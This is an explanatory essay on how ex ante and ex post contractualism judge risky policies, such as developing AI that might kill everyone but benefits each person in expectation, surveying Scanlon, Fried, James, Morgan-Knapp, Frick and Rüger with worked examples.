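# Ex ante and ex post contractualism on AI risks that benefit everyone in expectation

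## What it means to justify a risk to each person

Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if the person doing it could not justify it to everyone it affects. The version philosophers discuss most comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which presents it as a rival to utilitarianism, the theory that we ought to bring about the greatest total well-being. Many standard examples in this literature stipulate exactly what each option will do to whom, but real choices seldom come with that certainty, and contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Some hold that a risky policy is acceptable if each person's prospects under it are good enough beforehand. Others hold that whoever adopts the policy must be able to justify it to the people who turn out to lose by it.

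The two answers may differ for the development of advanced AI. Suppose that a future system might kill everyone, but that if it does not, everyone will benefit from cured diseases and longer lives. Suppose also that the gains are large enough to leave each person *better off in expectation*, meaning that her possible gains and losses, each multiplied by its probability, add up to a net gain. Is that enough to justify the risk to each person?

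People who know the field take both the risks and the benefits of AI seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions. They still put the probability of a catastrophe above 5% for every kind of risk and above 10% for five of them, though a catastrophe in this sense need not kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive can expect longer lives if someone builds superintelligence fairly soon, even at a high risk of disaster.

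Contractualists who write about risk have discussed cases such as vaccines, air travel and speeding ambulances. Nobody appears to have applied their dispute to imposing AI risk. The nearest work is Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism Then AMF*, which is about charity. It considers whether a contractualist should move money from the Against Malaria Foundation to preventing existential catastrophe, and concludes that the world's poorest people have the stronger claim. Whether anyone may impose such a risk is a separate question, and a verdict on AI drawn from the contractualists' principles is an inference, not a position they have taken.

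### Scanlon's test

Scanlon judges acts by way of principles. His formula, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, is that an act is wrong if any set of principles "that no one could reasonably reject" would disallow it. This is roughly the same as saying that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject.

The word "could" means that the test depends on the reasons people have to object, not on whether they actually consent. Someone may have a decisive reason to object to exploitation even if they meekly put up with it, and a person who objects out of spite may have no reason to do so.

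Contractualists count only the reasons a person has on her own behalf for objecting to a principle, because of what life under it would be like for her. Such a reason is her *complaint*, and this limit on which reasons count is called the individualist restriction. She can complain that a principle would leave her in pain, shorten her life, or treat her as an inferior because of her race, but not that it lowers total happiness or makes many other people suffer, since those things don't happen to her. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, adds that complaints belong to standpoints rather than to actual people with all their quirks, so they depend on what someone in that position would normally have reason to want.

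Almost any principle burdens somebody, so whether a person can reasonably reject one depends on the alternatives as well as on their own complaint. Here Scanlon relied on what Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, and others call the Greater Burden Principle: it is unreasonable to reject a principle because of the burden it puts on you if every alternative would put a much greater burden on someone else. In a simple case, contractualists compare a principle that permits an act with one that forbids it, and find the strongest complaint that any single person has against each. Nobody can reasonably reject the principle that faces the weaker complaint.

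Endörfer gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. The strongest complaint against permitting this is Bob's, since he would die, while the strongest complaint against prohibiting it is one person's slight discomfort. Ten million people have that complaint, but none of them has a stronger one, so killing Bob is wrong.

Unlike the parties in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the people in Scanlon's imagined discussion know who they are. Rawls's parties choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own identities or circumstances. Rawls used the veil to make self-interested choosers care about everybody, since each of them might turn out to be anybody. Scanlon doesn't need the veil because his people want to be able to justify themselves to one another, so they consider each other's complaints.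 The difference becomes important under risk, because when nobody knows who will suffer a harm, people's actual ignorance works rather like Rawls's veil, and contractualists have to decide how much it should count.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) explains why we should care about passing this test by considering what we can say to a person who objects to how she has fared. If the principles pass, we can tell her that their justification took her reasons as seriously as anyone else's. Scanlon thinks this is an attractive way to live with other people, and doubts that there is a deeper reason to care about the test.

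### Why complaints do not add up

Scanlon's best-known case against adding complaints together is the Transmitter Room. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) reprints it from Scanlon's 1998 book. Equipment at a television station has fallen on Jones's arm. His hand is crushed, and he is getting very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for 15 minutes, but it is broadcasting a World Cup match to a large audience, and the match has an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if they wait. Should they free him now or after the match?

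If we decide by adding up well-being, whether to rescue Jones depends on how many people are watching. If one viewer's irritation counts for a millionth as much as Jones's hour of agony, the irritation of a million viewers equals his agony and that of two million outweighs it. Scanlon holds that the size of the audience does not matter. The rescuers must act at once, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as Jones's and the viewers cannot combine theirs. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, finds this plainly right. Bertram, blogging during the 2006 tournament, was less sure that ordinary people would agree, though he was at least half joking.

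The ban on adding up different people's complaints is harder to accept when the harms are of similar size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes six swimmers stranded by the tide, five on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard who can reach only one rock in time. All six have the same complaint against a principle that lets them drown, so if we compare complaints strictly one against one, it seems the lifeguard should toss a coin. Derek Parfit suggested a more extreme case, in which either one person will be in agony for a hundred years or a million people will be in agony for a hundred years less a day. The one person's complaint is stronger than anyone else's by a single day of agony, so the same method seems to favor sparing that person over the million.

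Scanlon now thinks the strict comparison was a mistake. In the 2025 paper, he argues that a person deciding whether to reject a principle must consider everyone who would lose if she rejected it, not only the one who would lose most. Their reasons add up in the ordinary way because they all bear on a single decision. Scanlon gives the example of a father deciding whether to stay at work. His wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice, and together these give him more reason to go home than either would alone. So the lone swimmer cannot reasonably reject a principle of saving the five, because one of the five has a reason that balances hers and the other four have further reasons against her rejecting it.

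Unlike reasons against rejecting a principle, reasons for rejecting it still do not add up, because no one person has the combined complaint of several people.

This could allow the football audience's enjoyment to count against the rescue again, which Scanlon tries to prevent by limiting which reasons add up. On the new account, reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision at hand, and a rescuer does not have to consider strangers' momentary enjoyment while a man lies in great pain. (The number of viewers does matter when the company schedules routine maintenance.) Scanlon admits that he has no general account of relevance and knows of no good general account of when many smaller burdens outweigh a few larger ones. The paper is not about risk, and both Suikkanen and Endörfer set out their positions on risk using the older, one-against-one comparison. That comparison is the right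 place to start, as long as one remembers that Scanlon, who invented it, has given it up.

### The separateness of persons

An older objection to utilitarianism motivates the ban. A sensible person will often accept a loss for a larger gain later. She has a tooth out, or works through one weekend to have the next one free, and the gain makes up for the loss because both fall within her own life. Rawls objected that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as though its members were parts of one large person. An online introduction to utilitarianism, under the heading *Separateness of Persons*, quotes his charge that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". If I lose a leg so that you and many others can have slightly easier lives, total wellbeing may go up, but nobody has compensated me for my loss.

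Thomas Nagel developed the same thought into a positive proposal in his essay "Equality". He suggested that moral assessment should consider each person's point of view separately and look for the outcome that is least unacceptable to the person with the strongest objection to it. Scanlon's comparison of complaints is related to this idea. Steuwer, in *One by one moral theory*, likewise understands respect for the separateness of persons as requiring us to consider each point of view separately.

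It is less clear that the objection refutes anybody. A handout in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* points to a gap in Rawls's argument. The fact that later gains can make up for earlier losses might explain why maximizing is appropriate within one life, but it does not show that maximizing is inappropriate elsewhere. A utilitarian can grant that your gain does nothing for me and still think that if one of us must lose, it should be the one who loses less. Hirose's *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons* (2013) examines several readings of "the separateness of persons" and rejects the claim that adding up gains and losses across people neglects it. The objection is probably best read as a statement of what contractualists want, which is a justification they can give to each person individually, so it will not persuade someone who does not want that.

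Risk makes the idea harder to apply. A patient who agrees to an operation with a small chance of death weighs some of her own possible futures against others. No one else bears a burden for her chance of a cure, and in that respect the operation is like the tooth example. But if she dies, she never gets the health she would have had in the other futures, and nothing in her life makes up for what she lost. If a whole population runs this sort of risk and some of its members die, the survivors have the gains and the dead have the losses. This is the pattern Rawls complained of, and it arises even though everyone stood to gain beforehand. Most of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether the people who died got anything out of the policy, if what they got was a good chance of a benefit that went to others.

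### One death among a thousand

*Ex ante Pareto* is the principle that if an option is better in expectation for every person than every alternative, we should choose it. (*Ex ante* means "from beforehand", and Pareto is the economist Vilfredo Pareto.) The principle is appealing because if each person, thinking only of her own prospects, has most reason to want the same option, it is hard to say on whose behalf anyone would refuse it. But its condition is demanding. An AI programme that gave each of us better prospects than no AI would not meet it if a slower and more careful programme gave each of us even better prospects.

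Consider a policy that will kill exactly one of 1,000 people. Chance will pick the victim, nobody can find out beforehand who it will be, and each of the 1,000 has 40 years left to live. The 999 survivors each receive some benefit, and to keep the arithmetic simple we can measure it in days of extra life. For any one of the 1,000, then, the policy is a 0.001 chance of losing 40 years and a 0.999 chance of getting the benefit. Her expected loss is 0.001 × 40 = 0.04 years, or a little under 15 days. She is better off in expectation if

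0.999 × benefit > 0.04 years,

which means that the benefit must be worth more than 0.04 / 0.999 years. That is again about 15 days.

Suppose the benefit is 30 days. Each person's expected gain, after allowing for the risk of death, is then about 15 days. If the only alternative is to do nothing, ex ante Pareto counts in favour of the policy.

*Ex ante contractualists* agree, because they measure complaints by prospects. In Suikkanen's description, a person multiplies each burden that a principle might bring her by its likelihood and adds up the results. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Korbinian Rüger, a critic of the approach, similarly describes the strength of a person's claim as depending on the policy's expected value for her. In the example, nobody has a complaint against the policy, since it offers everyone a net gain, but each person can complain that a ban would deprive her of 15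 days in expectation. So nobody can reasonably reject the policy. The 1,000 sums happen to be equal, but each covers only one person's possible futures, so the argument never adds one person's gains to another's.

*Ex post contractualists* measure complaints by what happens to people in the outcomes that a policy may bring about. Under this policy, someone is certain to lose 40 years of life (about 14,600 days), while no survivor gains more than 30 days. When the victim's loss is compared with each survivor's gain individually, she can reasonably reject any principle that permits the policy, even though nobody can yet identify her.

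The label can mislead. It suggests that one has to wait for the death before passing judgement, and Steuwer asks what use a theory of risk could be if it looked only to outcomes that nobody yet knows. Endörfer explains that the standpoint is an imagined one. The decision-maker takes it up in advance, in the knowledge that somebody is going to occupy it. Both camps are therefore advising the same person at the same moment with the same information, and they differ over what she owes to the one who will die. (Scanlon was at first on the ex post side and later moved away from it.)

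The two views set very different thresholds for the benefit. On the ex ante view, the policy becomes acceptable once the benefit to each survivor passes 15 days. On the ex post view, with complaints compared one against one, even ten years for each survivor is not enough, because a survivor would need to gain about 40 years to have a complaint that matched the victim's. In a population of *N* people with one death, the ex ante threshold is 40 / (*N* − 1) years, which is about 21 minutes for a million people. The ex post threshold stays at about 40 years regardless of population size.

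The utilitarian threshold is also about 15 days, because 999 people who gain 15 days each gain roughly 40 years in total. When everyone has the same prospects, the expected total is one person's expectation multiplied by the number of people, so whatever is good for each person in expectation is also good for the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a problem for ex ante contractualists, because they want an alternative to utilitarianism but reach the same verdicts here. Ex ante contractualists can reply that they reach these verdicts without adding across persons, and that the two views diverge once prospects differ, as when some people bear a risk and others enjoy the benefit.

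Scanlon's later view might soften the ex post verdict. If the survivors' gains can add up as reasons for the victim not to reject the policy, then several extra years of life for each of 999 people could perhaps outweigh the victim's 40 years, provided that gains of this size are relevant when someone's life is at stake. It seems more doubtful that thirty extra days each could do so. This argument extrapolates from a paper about rescues and football matches, and it depends on which gains count as relevant, which Scanlon leaves to judgement.

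The example is simpler than most real risks. It assumes that a day of life is worth the same to everyone and that nobody has reason to be especially wary of gambles. A more cautious person might want 20 or 50 days before she considered the policy a good bet, which would raise the ex ante threshold but not resolve the dispute. The assumption that exactly one person will die matters more. If each of the 1,000 ran an independent one-in-a-thousand risk, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody died, and ex post contractualists disagree about how to count the complaint of a victim who may never exist. The AI catastrophe in the opening question differs even more from the example because it would kill everyone or no one, so there would be no survivors who benefited from a policy that had killed others.

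## The sceptical view: neither version can handle risk

In the example of the thousand people, ex ante contractualists agreed with utilitarians, and ex post contractualists rejected the policy. Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) that both results extend beyond this example. On her view, contractualists who judge risks beforehand end up agreeing with utilitarians, who simply add up gains and losses, while those who judge by outcomes have to forbid almost everything.

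Fried, a law professor at Stanford, writes about useful activities that risk injuring or killing others, such as driving or putting up a building. She asks whether people may engage in them and how careful they must be, and leaves aside what they owe to anyone they hurt. Such activities cause nearly all unintended harm. She thinks that if contractualists have no alternative to aggregation for these activities, it matters little that they have one for runaway trolley cases.

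### Fried's dilemma

On the ex ante version, each person judges a principle by her own prospects. She knows her circumstances, her tastes and how much she dislikes gambling, but not what will happen to her. She will want the principle with the greatest expected benefit to her. If everyone else's prospects resemble hers, they will want the same principle, and it will also have the greatest expected total benefit. Contractualists reach this principle by different reasoning from people who simply maximise the expected total. Fried grants that this difference may be important, but asks whether contractualists would ever tell anyone to act differently.

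This agreement holds only if people have roughly equal chances of gaining and losing, similar preferences about outcomes, and ordinary levels of caution and altruism. Fried admits that these conditions sometimes fail, but she thinks the failures are exceptional in cases of injury and death, because we usually don't know who differs from the average, or can't do anything systematic about it if we do. An AI risk that fell on everyone and left everyone better off in expectation would come close to her standard case, although her own examples are planes, roads and building sites.

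Ex post contractualism judges a principle by how each person will actually fare under it. Someone who will die under the principle can reject it, as long as some alternative has a less terrible worst outcome. Sooner or later a plane or a crane will fall on somebody, and her death is worse than any one traveller's longer journey. Somebody can therefore veto virtually any action, a result Fried calls "moral gridlock", borrowing John Broome's phrase.

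Many of Scanlon's followers seem to have thought that, because only individuals' own reasons count, they had to let people judge principles knowing how they would turn out for them. Fried argues that this doesn't follow. Before any accident, Jane might agree that rescuers should save five people rather than one, and then want to withdraw her agreement on learning that she is the one. She speaks only for herself both times, so the ban on combining different people's complaints doesn't settle which of her two judgements should count. Fried seems to be right about this, and ex ante contractualists such as Johann Frick can accept the point, since they keep the ban but assess principles without that foreknowledge.

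Elizabeth Ashford, in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism* (2003), had already made this objection to the ex post reading. People often turn to contractualism because utilitarianism seems too demanding. Ashford argues that, as the world is now, contractualists owe people in need about as much as utilitarians do, and that in a better world utilitarianism would become less demanding but contractualism would not. Christopher Morgan-Knapp, in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (2015), quotes her reasoning about activities that expose a few bystanders to a remote risk of death. Giving up all such activities might leave millions of people much poorer. But as long as their lives were still well worth living, each of them would lose less than the person the activity would have killed, and a contractualist who compares individual complaints in pairs cannot add their losses together.

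Ashford's proviso makes her version more believable than complete gridlock, because prohibiting risky activities also causes deaths. Frances Kamm imagines a town whose ambulance, by speeding, saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. A patient who foresees that she would die in a slow ambulance has as strong a complaint as the pedestrian, so neither has a veto. In his 1998 book, Scanlon lets the number of people on each side break such ties. Fried replies that nearly everything we do or forbid could lead to somebody's death. If probabilities don't count, nearly every choice would then be a tie settled by numbers, and contractualists would reach aggregation by way of tie-breaking.

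### Certain harm and mere risk

Most contractualists have looked for a compromise. According to Fried, they most often give a complaint full weight when someone is certain to suffer and discount it when harm is only possible. Kamm would let the ambulance speed, but she would not let the town rig it so that the driver can't brake for a pedestrian, even if braking would kill five patients on board. By then the pedestrian is about to die, and the policy is no longer in his interest. Similarly, Scanlon would free Jones from the transmitter at once but would let a company build new transmission towers, even if it knows that some workers will probably suffer injuries as bad as Jones's, provided it takes adequate precautions.

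Fried doubts that we can draw a line between certain and risky harms. Even a loaded gun can misfire, and whether a death counts as certain depends on how we describe the act. Suppose a vaccine kills one person in a million and doctors give it to ten million people. We can describe the same program as a tiny risk to each person or as about ten deaths.

This objection works against a sharp line but not against a gradual one. A pedestrian in front of an ambulance that can't brake is almost sure to die, while each resident ran only a tiny risk when the town adopted the policy. A contractualist can weigh complaints by probability without deciding where certainty begins. Probabilities do not tell her when to ask, though, and Fried's main worry is that contractualists let this depend on how the story happens to be told. In a case from Sophia Reibetanz, a hundred laborers are working in a field that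 contains one unexploded mine. A bystander can disarm it, but will certainly catch pneumonia. If he doesn't, one laborer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia, and nobody knows which one. Discounted by its probability, each laborer's complaint is

1/100 × 10 = 1/10

of the bystander's, so he may leave the mine where it is. Hardly anyone accepts that. If somebody found out which laborer was going to step on the mine, the same method would require the bystander to act.

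James Lenman proposes asking both questions at once. His example is a careful lorry driver who kills a child who runs into the road. The driver's conduct must be justifiable to the grieving parents, but they must make due allowance for what he could have known. Fried thinks this makes one standpoint redundant. If the parents may object only to driving that was already unreasonable before the accident, their later standpoint adds nothing. If their loss can make careful driving wrong, the driver cannot tell how he ought to drive.

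Fried's last objection to the compromise is that it settles very little. People nearly always have to act before anyone knows who will be hurt, so contractualists who keep only the certain harms and leave risks to aggregation give up almost all real decisions. She calls what remains a "luxury concession" to our dislike of aggregation, possible because such cases are rare.

### How careful is careful enough?

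For most useful activities, the practical question is how much care to require. Stanford Law School's *On Trolley Cars, Blame, and Other Diversions* reports Fried's favorite example, in which a driver who keeps to 55 miles an hour might still kill a cyclist. The risk would be lower at 45, and lower still at 35 or 10, but no speed is perfectly safe. Philosophers reply that people may drive as long as they aren't negligent. When Fried asks what "negligent" means, they always give her some version of cost-benefit analysis.

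Fried works through a stadium example in more detail. The stadium would give 100,000 spectators enjoyment worth $100 each per year, or $10 million in total. If the builders spend $1 million protecting passers-by, they can expect four deaths. Spending $10 million lowers this to two and spending $50 billion lowers it to one, but no amount lowers it to zero. The first increase in spending therefore costs $4.5 million per life saved, and saving the next life costs nearly $50 billion. An ex post contractualist who strictly compared individual complaints could not allow the stadium. One who allows it with "reasonable" precautions must explain why the builders may stop short of spending $50 billion, and Fried suspects the explanation will be that this is too much money to spend on saving one life.

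The example illustrates a general problem for contractualists, who want people to be free to pursue their own projects and also to be safe from injury by others. Most projects carry some risk to someone, so protecting either interest means giving up some of the other. Fried concludes that any workable rule must trade one against the other and take into account how many people are on each side. In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2012), a companion article about accident law, she calls cost-benefit analysis "the only game in town" for setting standards of conduct.

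Fried is surely right that we need trade-offs, but it is less clear that we need to add up people's interests. Peter Vallentyne, in his review of her later book *Facing Up to Scarcity*, complains that she tends to conflate the two. A rule that always favors the worst-off person trades other people's interests against that person's without adding them up. A contractualist could also avoid adding in the stadium case. If the 100,000 spectators had to pay the $50 billion, each would owe $500,000, and a contractualist could say that this is too much to ask of any one spectator to slightly reduce any one passer-by's risk.

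Lawyers have proposed a rule of roughly this kind. Under the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it prevented. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* defends a version for cases with many parties, in which courts compare burdens and losses in pairs, starting with the person who has the highest burden and the person with the highest expected loss. Suppose a factory owner could spend $1 million to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death from each of a million neighbors, and we value a life at $10 million. The neighbors' expected losses total $10 million, which is a strong reason to spend the money. But a pairwise comparison sets the owner's $1 million against one neighbor's $10, so she may keep her money. This case has the same structure as the mine, with money in place of pneumonia.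 Pairwise comparison is a workable alternative to aggregation, but it can demand too little care when the burden falls on one person and small risks fall on many.

Scanlon's later view eases this difficulty, since he now lets the neighbors' reasons add up against the owner's refusal. Fried could fairly cite this change as support for her position.

### James on good and bad aggregation

Aaron James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), accepts that contractualists face Fried's choice and says they should judge risks beforehand. He denies that this makes them utilitarians, arguing that they can distinguish the "bad aggregation" characteristic of utilitarianism from the "good aggregation" that public life requires.

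A utilitarian thinks the larger total is reason enough for officials to add up costs and benefits. James separates the officials' calculation from the principle that permits it. A transport agency may compare total costs with total benefits under a principle that each person can have reason to accept on her own behalf. Even if everyone benefits in expectation, the principle fails if anyone has a reasonable complaint against the particular risks she has to bear. James considers a forced lottery that picks people for medical experiments in order to save millions from death. Each person's chance of being picked might be tiny, but James thinks the question is how much weight to give a person's interest in controlling her own body. That interest might rule out the lottery however favorable the odds.

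Lenman would hold governments that set speed limits to a stricter standard than individual drivers, because risks that are tiny for one driver become certain deaths across a whole country. Fried objects that it makes no sense to judge the same driving differently depending on whether we look at one trip or all of them. According to James, drivers and regulators have different things to keep track of. The chance of killing someone on a single trip to the store may be too small for a law-abiding driver to consider, but a regulator can see the pattern over thousands of trips and should set the rules accordingly. This seems right, and it removes the appearance of a double standard, since the driver then obeys the regulator's limit.

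James is less convincing about the mine case. He suggests treating it as an easy rescue, in which we don't discount each laborer's claim by the chance that he will be the victim. This gives the right answer, that the bystander has to disarm the mine. But contractualists who measure complaints by prospects are supposed to discount claims by that chance.

This meets only part of Fried's challenge. James explains well why a contractualist can use cost-benefit analysis without believing what utilitarians believe, but Fried had set that question aside and asked for different instructions. James's clearest example of a different instruction concerns conscripting people for experiments. For ordinary accidents, where everyone runs about the same risk for about the same benefit, he gives officials much the same advice as she does. He would add that following this advice takes judgment, and that the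 precision of cost-benefit analysis is largely an illusion because someone has to defend the choice of what to count.

### People who expect to lose

Fried makes an exception for risks that are uneven from the start. The standard example is Amish farmers living under a flight path. They hardly benefit from air travel, so even a tiny chance that a plane will fall on them may leave them worse off in expectation. A more common case is a toxic waste dump that a government puts beside a poor town because land there is cheap. Residents can object before anything has gone wrong, and Fried would give them a larger say, or even a veto if the burden on everyone else is manageable. She doubts that contractualists will keep objecting to such risks for long, because most large projects burden some group more than others. Scanlon discussed a version of the flight-path case and concluded that a ban on flying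 would be "too confining".

Morgan-Knapp bases his answer to Fried on this exception. He wants to defend the Precautionary Principle, which he takes to mean that regulators should be more cautious than they would be if they only maximized expected benefit. Suppose that pollution gives each of a million people a 1-in-500,000 chance of fatal cancer, so that about two will die, but everyone benefits in expectation. Morgan-Knapp first concedes that contractualists who judge beforehand must permit this pollution, just as a cost-benefit analyst would. This doesn't trouble him, because contractualists object to harming some people for the benefit of others, and here everyone gains in expectation.

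The two approaches differ when some people expect to lose, as Morgan-Knapp thinks he would if companies drilled for shale gas near his home. On his rule, regulators should permit a risky activity only if nobody's expected value is negative. Instead of banning an activity that fails this test, they can change it until it passes. They can require more safety, such as better well casings than a cost-benefit analyst would ask for, or move some of the gains to the people at risk. A tax on air travel could pay for Amish schools or medical care. Gas companies could put money into a fund for future victims, perhaps by buying bonds that they get back with interest, minus whatever the fund has paid out. Morgan-Knapp notes that payment after the event does nothing for people who die at once, so those at risk of such a death may have to receive their benefits in advance. If a catastrophe killed everyone,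 the fund could not compensate anyone.

Fried anticipated the move to compensation. She wrote that if contractualists allow projects whenever the losers are paid, they leave the choice of which risks to run entirely to aggregation and keep only the question of who pays. This is partly fair. When money can make up for the losses and payments cost little to arrange, any project that passes a cost-benefit test produces enough for the winners to compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Companies would presumably also pay residents instead of improving their wells whenever that was cheaper, so the rule might add little caution. Still, it matters a great deal whether a dump's neighbors gain from it. Morgan-Knapp's rule also stops projects whose losses money can't make up for, which a cost-benefit test might allow.

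His rule may even be stricter than contractualism requires. An Amish farmer's expected loss from air travel is tiny, and a frequent flyer would lose more in expectation from a ban, so comparing expected burdens gives the farmer no veto. The comparison could still give the farmer a claim to compensation, because a third option is to allow flights but tax them slightly for the farmers' benefit, and a passenger who pays a few cents has hardly any complaint against that.

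### Fried's later verdict

In *Facing Up To Risk* (2018), Fried extends the charge to libertarians and to Kantian liberals generally. They all reject the idea that greater benefits to others can offset harm to one person, and she argues that nobody can act on this view, because we never know exactly what our actions will do. The number of people affected will end up mattering, and the few will routinely lose out to the many. She adds that the mistake does harm outside philosophy when it influences policy.

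*Can Contractualism Be Saved?*, a chapter in her 2020 book *Facing Up to Scarcity*, discusses the contractualists who had by then moved to the ex ante view. She allows that they have got rid of the old paradox, in which whether an act was wrong depended on how it turned out. But they still give priority to whoever has the worst prospects, and she thinks this brings equally serious problems, which confine the theory to a few stylized cases that rarely arise in life. In 2012 she had objected that judging acts beforehand gave the same answers as aggregation. The two criticisms are compatible, because the 2012 one applies when everyone's prospects are alike and the 2020 one when they differ.

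According to Vallentyne, Fried has in mind cases where a very small sacrifice by the worst-off person would bring a significant benefit to a billion others. Anyone who gives the worst-off absolute priority has to reject the sacrifice. But contractualists who compare the size of the burdens, as Scanlon's Greater Burden Principle requires, can accept it, because each of the billion would gain more than the worst-off person would lose. These contractualists have more difficulty when one person faces a substantial expected loss and each of the billion gains slightly less than that person loses. If the winners can compensate the loser, Morgan-Knapp's remedy is available. If they can't, a contractualist who still compares complaints one by one has to reject the benefit to the billion, and Fried's objection still holds.

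## The ex ante view: judge a policy by each person's prospects

Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is the defense of the ex ante view that critics discuss most. Frick wants to show that contractualists can care about how many people a policy affects without adding up their interests.

### Mass Vaccination

In Frick's main example, a virus is about to kill a million young children. Officials can save most or all of them, but they have the capacity to produce only one vaccine, which every child will then receive. There are three candidates:

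- The *paralyzing vaccine* saves every child, but the virus will permanently paralyze one of each child's legs, so they will all walk on crutches.
- The *chancy vaccine* gives each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of escaping unharmed. In the remaining case it does nothing and the child dies. Each child's chance is independent of the others'.
- The *selective vaccine* fully protects 999,000 children but is useless for the other 1,000 because of their genotype. The officials know who these children are.

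Frick builds two cases from these vaccines. In both, the officials can choose the paralyzing vaccine. The alternative is the chancy vaccine when the victims are unknown and the selective vaccine when they are known. He calls the children who would die after the chancy vaccine "luckless" and those who would die after the selective vaccine "doomed".

The expected number of deaths is 1,000 in both cases. With the chancy vaccine, the actual number would probably be within about 60 of 1,000. The chance that every child survives is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰, so officials who choose this vaccine know that children will die.

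Korbinian Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supplies some numbers for illustration. He puts life in full health at 10, life with one paralyzed leg at 8, and death at 0. The children can then expect the following:

| Vaccine | Most children | The 1,000 with the genotype |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyzing | 8 | 8 |
| Chancy | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Selective | 10 | 0 |

If the officials choose the selective vaccine over the paralyzing one, each doomed child loses 8 and every other child gains 2. Rüger notes that the loss is 8 rather than 10 because the alternative for the doomed children was life with a paralyzed leg. He thinks Frick overlooked this. The doomed children have by far the strongest complaint, so the officials should choose the paralyzing vaccine. Ex ante and ex post contractualists agree about this because nothing is uncertain.

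Ex ante and ex post contractualism disagree when the victims are unknown. Every child can expect 9.99 from the chancy vaccine and 8 from the paralyzing one, so Frick chooses the chancy vaccine. An ex post contractualist who compares complaints one against one has to give all million children the paralyzing vaccine, because each child who died under the chancy one would lose 8 by comparison, and no other child would gain more than 2. Frick also objects that this treats children who turn out to be unlucky the same as children who were certain to die from the start. Officials know that some children will die with either the chancy or the selective vaccine, but only with the selective vaccine do they know which ones.

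The chancy vaccine is better for each child as long as a paralyzed leg takes away more than a thousandth of the value of a healthy life. If a paralyzed leg makes life a fifth worse, as the number 8 implies, the chancy vaccine would be better for each child even with a 15% risk of death, which would kill about 150,000 children. Few people would accept that. But a parent who refused such a gamble for her own child would presumably also deny that a paralyzed leg makes life a fifth worse, so the problem may be the number 8 rather than Frick's method.

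### From one child to a million

Frick's main argument starts with a single child, Clara, who can have either the paralyzing vaccine or the chancy one. A guardian who cared only about Clara would choose the chancy vaccine, and since nobody else's interests are at stake, it is hard to see what could make this choice wrong. If Clara turns out to be the one in a thousand, that is terrible for her, but Frick thinks she has no complaint against the choice, since her guardian made it for her sake and on the best information available.

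Steuwer then adds a second child in the same position, for whom the treatment is available at no extra cost. Giving it to her does not affect Clara's chances, and the two children's claims do not compete, so what was right for each of them alone is right for both. The same reasoning applies to each further child, up to a million, and no step requires trading one child's interests against another's.

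At the end of the series, the officials can tell every child, including those who are dying, that they did what was best for that child given what they knew. They could not say this if they had chosen the paralyzing vaccine. Frick concludes that contractualists should accept ex ante Pareto. Rüger rejects the conclusion but calls the argument "very seductive".

Anyone who rejects it has to say where the series goes wrong. With one child, the chance that somebody dies is 0.1%. With about 700 children it is roughly even, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. If the chancy vaccine is wrong because it is sure to have a victim, it must become wrong somewhere along the way, although no child's prospects ever change. (Some ex post contractualists reply that a fully informed guardian would have refused the vaccine for at least one of the children.)

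Some of the argument's appeal may come from the example. The officials are trying to help the children and gain nothing for themselves, and the children who die are killed by a virus that would have killed them if nobody had acted. It is less obvious that favorable odds make it permissible to expose healthy people to a new lethal danger, as a company would by building a dangerous AI system. Still, Suikkanen points out that we accept immunizing children against serious but nonfatal diseases even when we know side effects may kill some of them. Those children would otherwise have lived, so favorable odds seem to justify some risks of this kind too.

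### Can the luckless child complain?

Sophia Reibetanz, who devised the case of the unexploded mine, argues that a victim's complaint has its full weight whenever we know there will be a victim, even if we don't know who, because the victim's identity makes no difference to what we owe her.

Frick replies by comparing a luckless child with Clara. The two faced the same odds, somebody chose for each of them on the same grounds, and they suffered the same fate. If the luckless child nevertheless has a stronger complaint than Clara, it must be because one of the other 999,999 children would have died even if she had been spared. Frick doesn't think she can object to this on her own behalf. To count it in her favor, we would have to combine what happens to her in one possible outcome with what happens to other children in other outcomes, which he regards as a disguised form of aggregation.

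Rüger answers that it is at least a different form of aggregation. He dislikes ordinary aggregation because nobody suffers the total. If a thousand people each have a headache, no one has a thousand headaches. But if a thousand people each run a 1-in-1,000 risk of death, at least one of them will probably die, and whoever dies suffers the whole harm. This explains why we should take small risks to many people seriously, but it doesn't show that the unlucky child has a stronger complaint than Clara, who would also suffer the whole harm of her death.

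Critics of the ex ante view also worry that it keeps people artificially ignorant of their own interests, as Rawls's veil does. In Mass Vaccination, though, the ignorance is real, and nobody is hiding anything from the children. Frick considers another vaccine that will fail for certain children, whom officials could identify only with a very expensive test. He thinks it is permissible to skip the test, because officials can tell each child that there are "justifiable limits on the resources" they have to spend on finding out more, and that on present evidence the vaccine is very likely to help her. Presumably they would have to run the test if it were cheap. It makes no difference to Frick whether a child's genes have already settled her fate or it is still open, because he uses "probability" to mean how likely something is on our evidence.

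### The decomposition test

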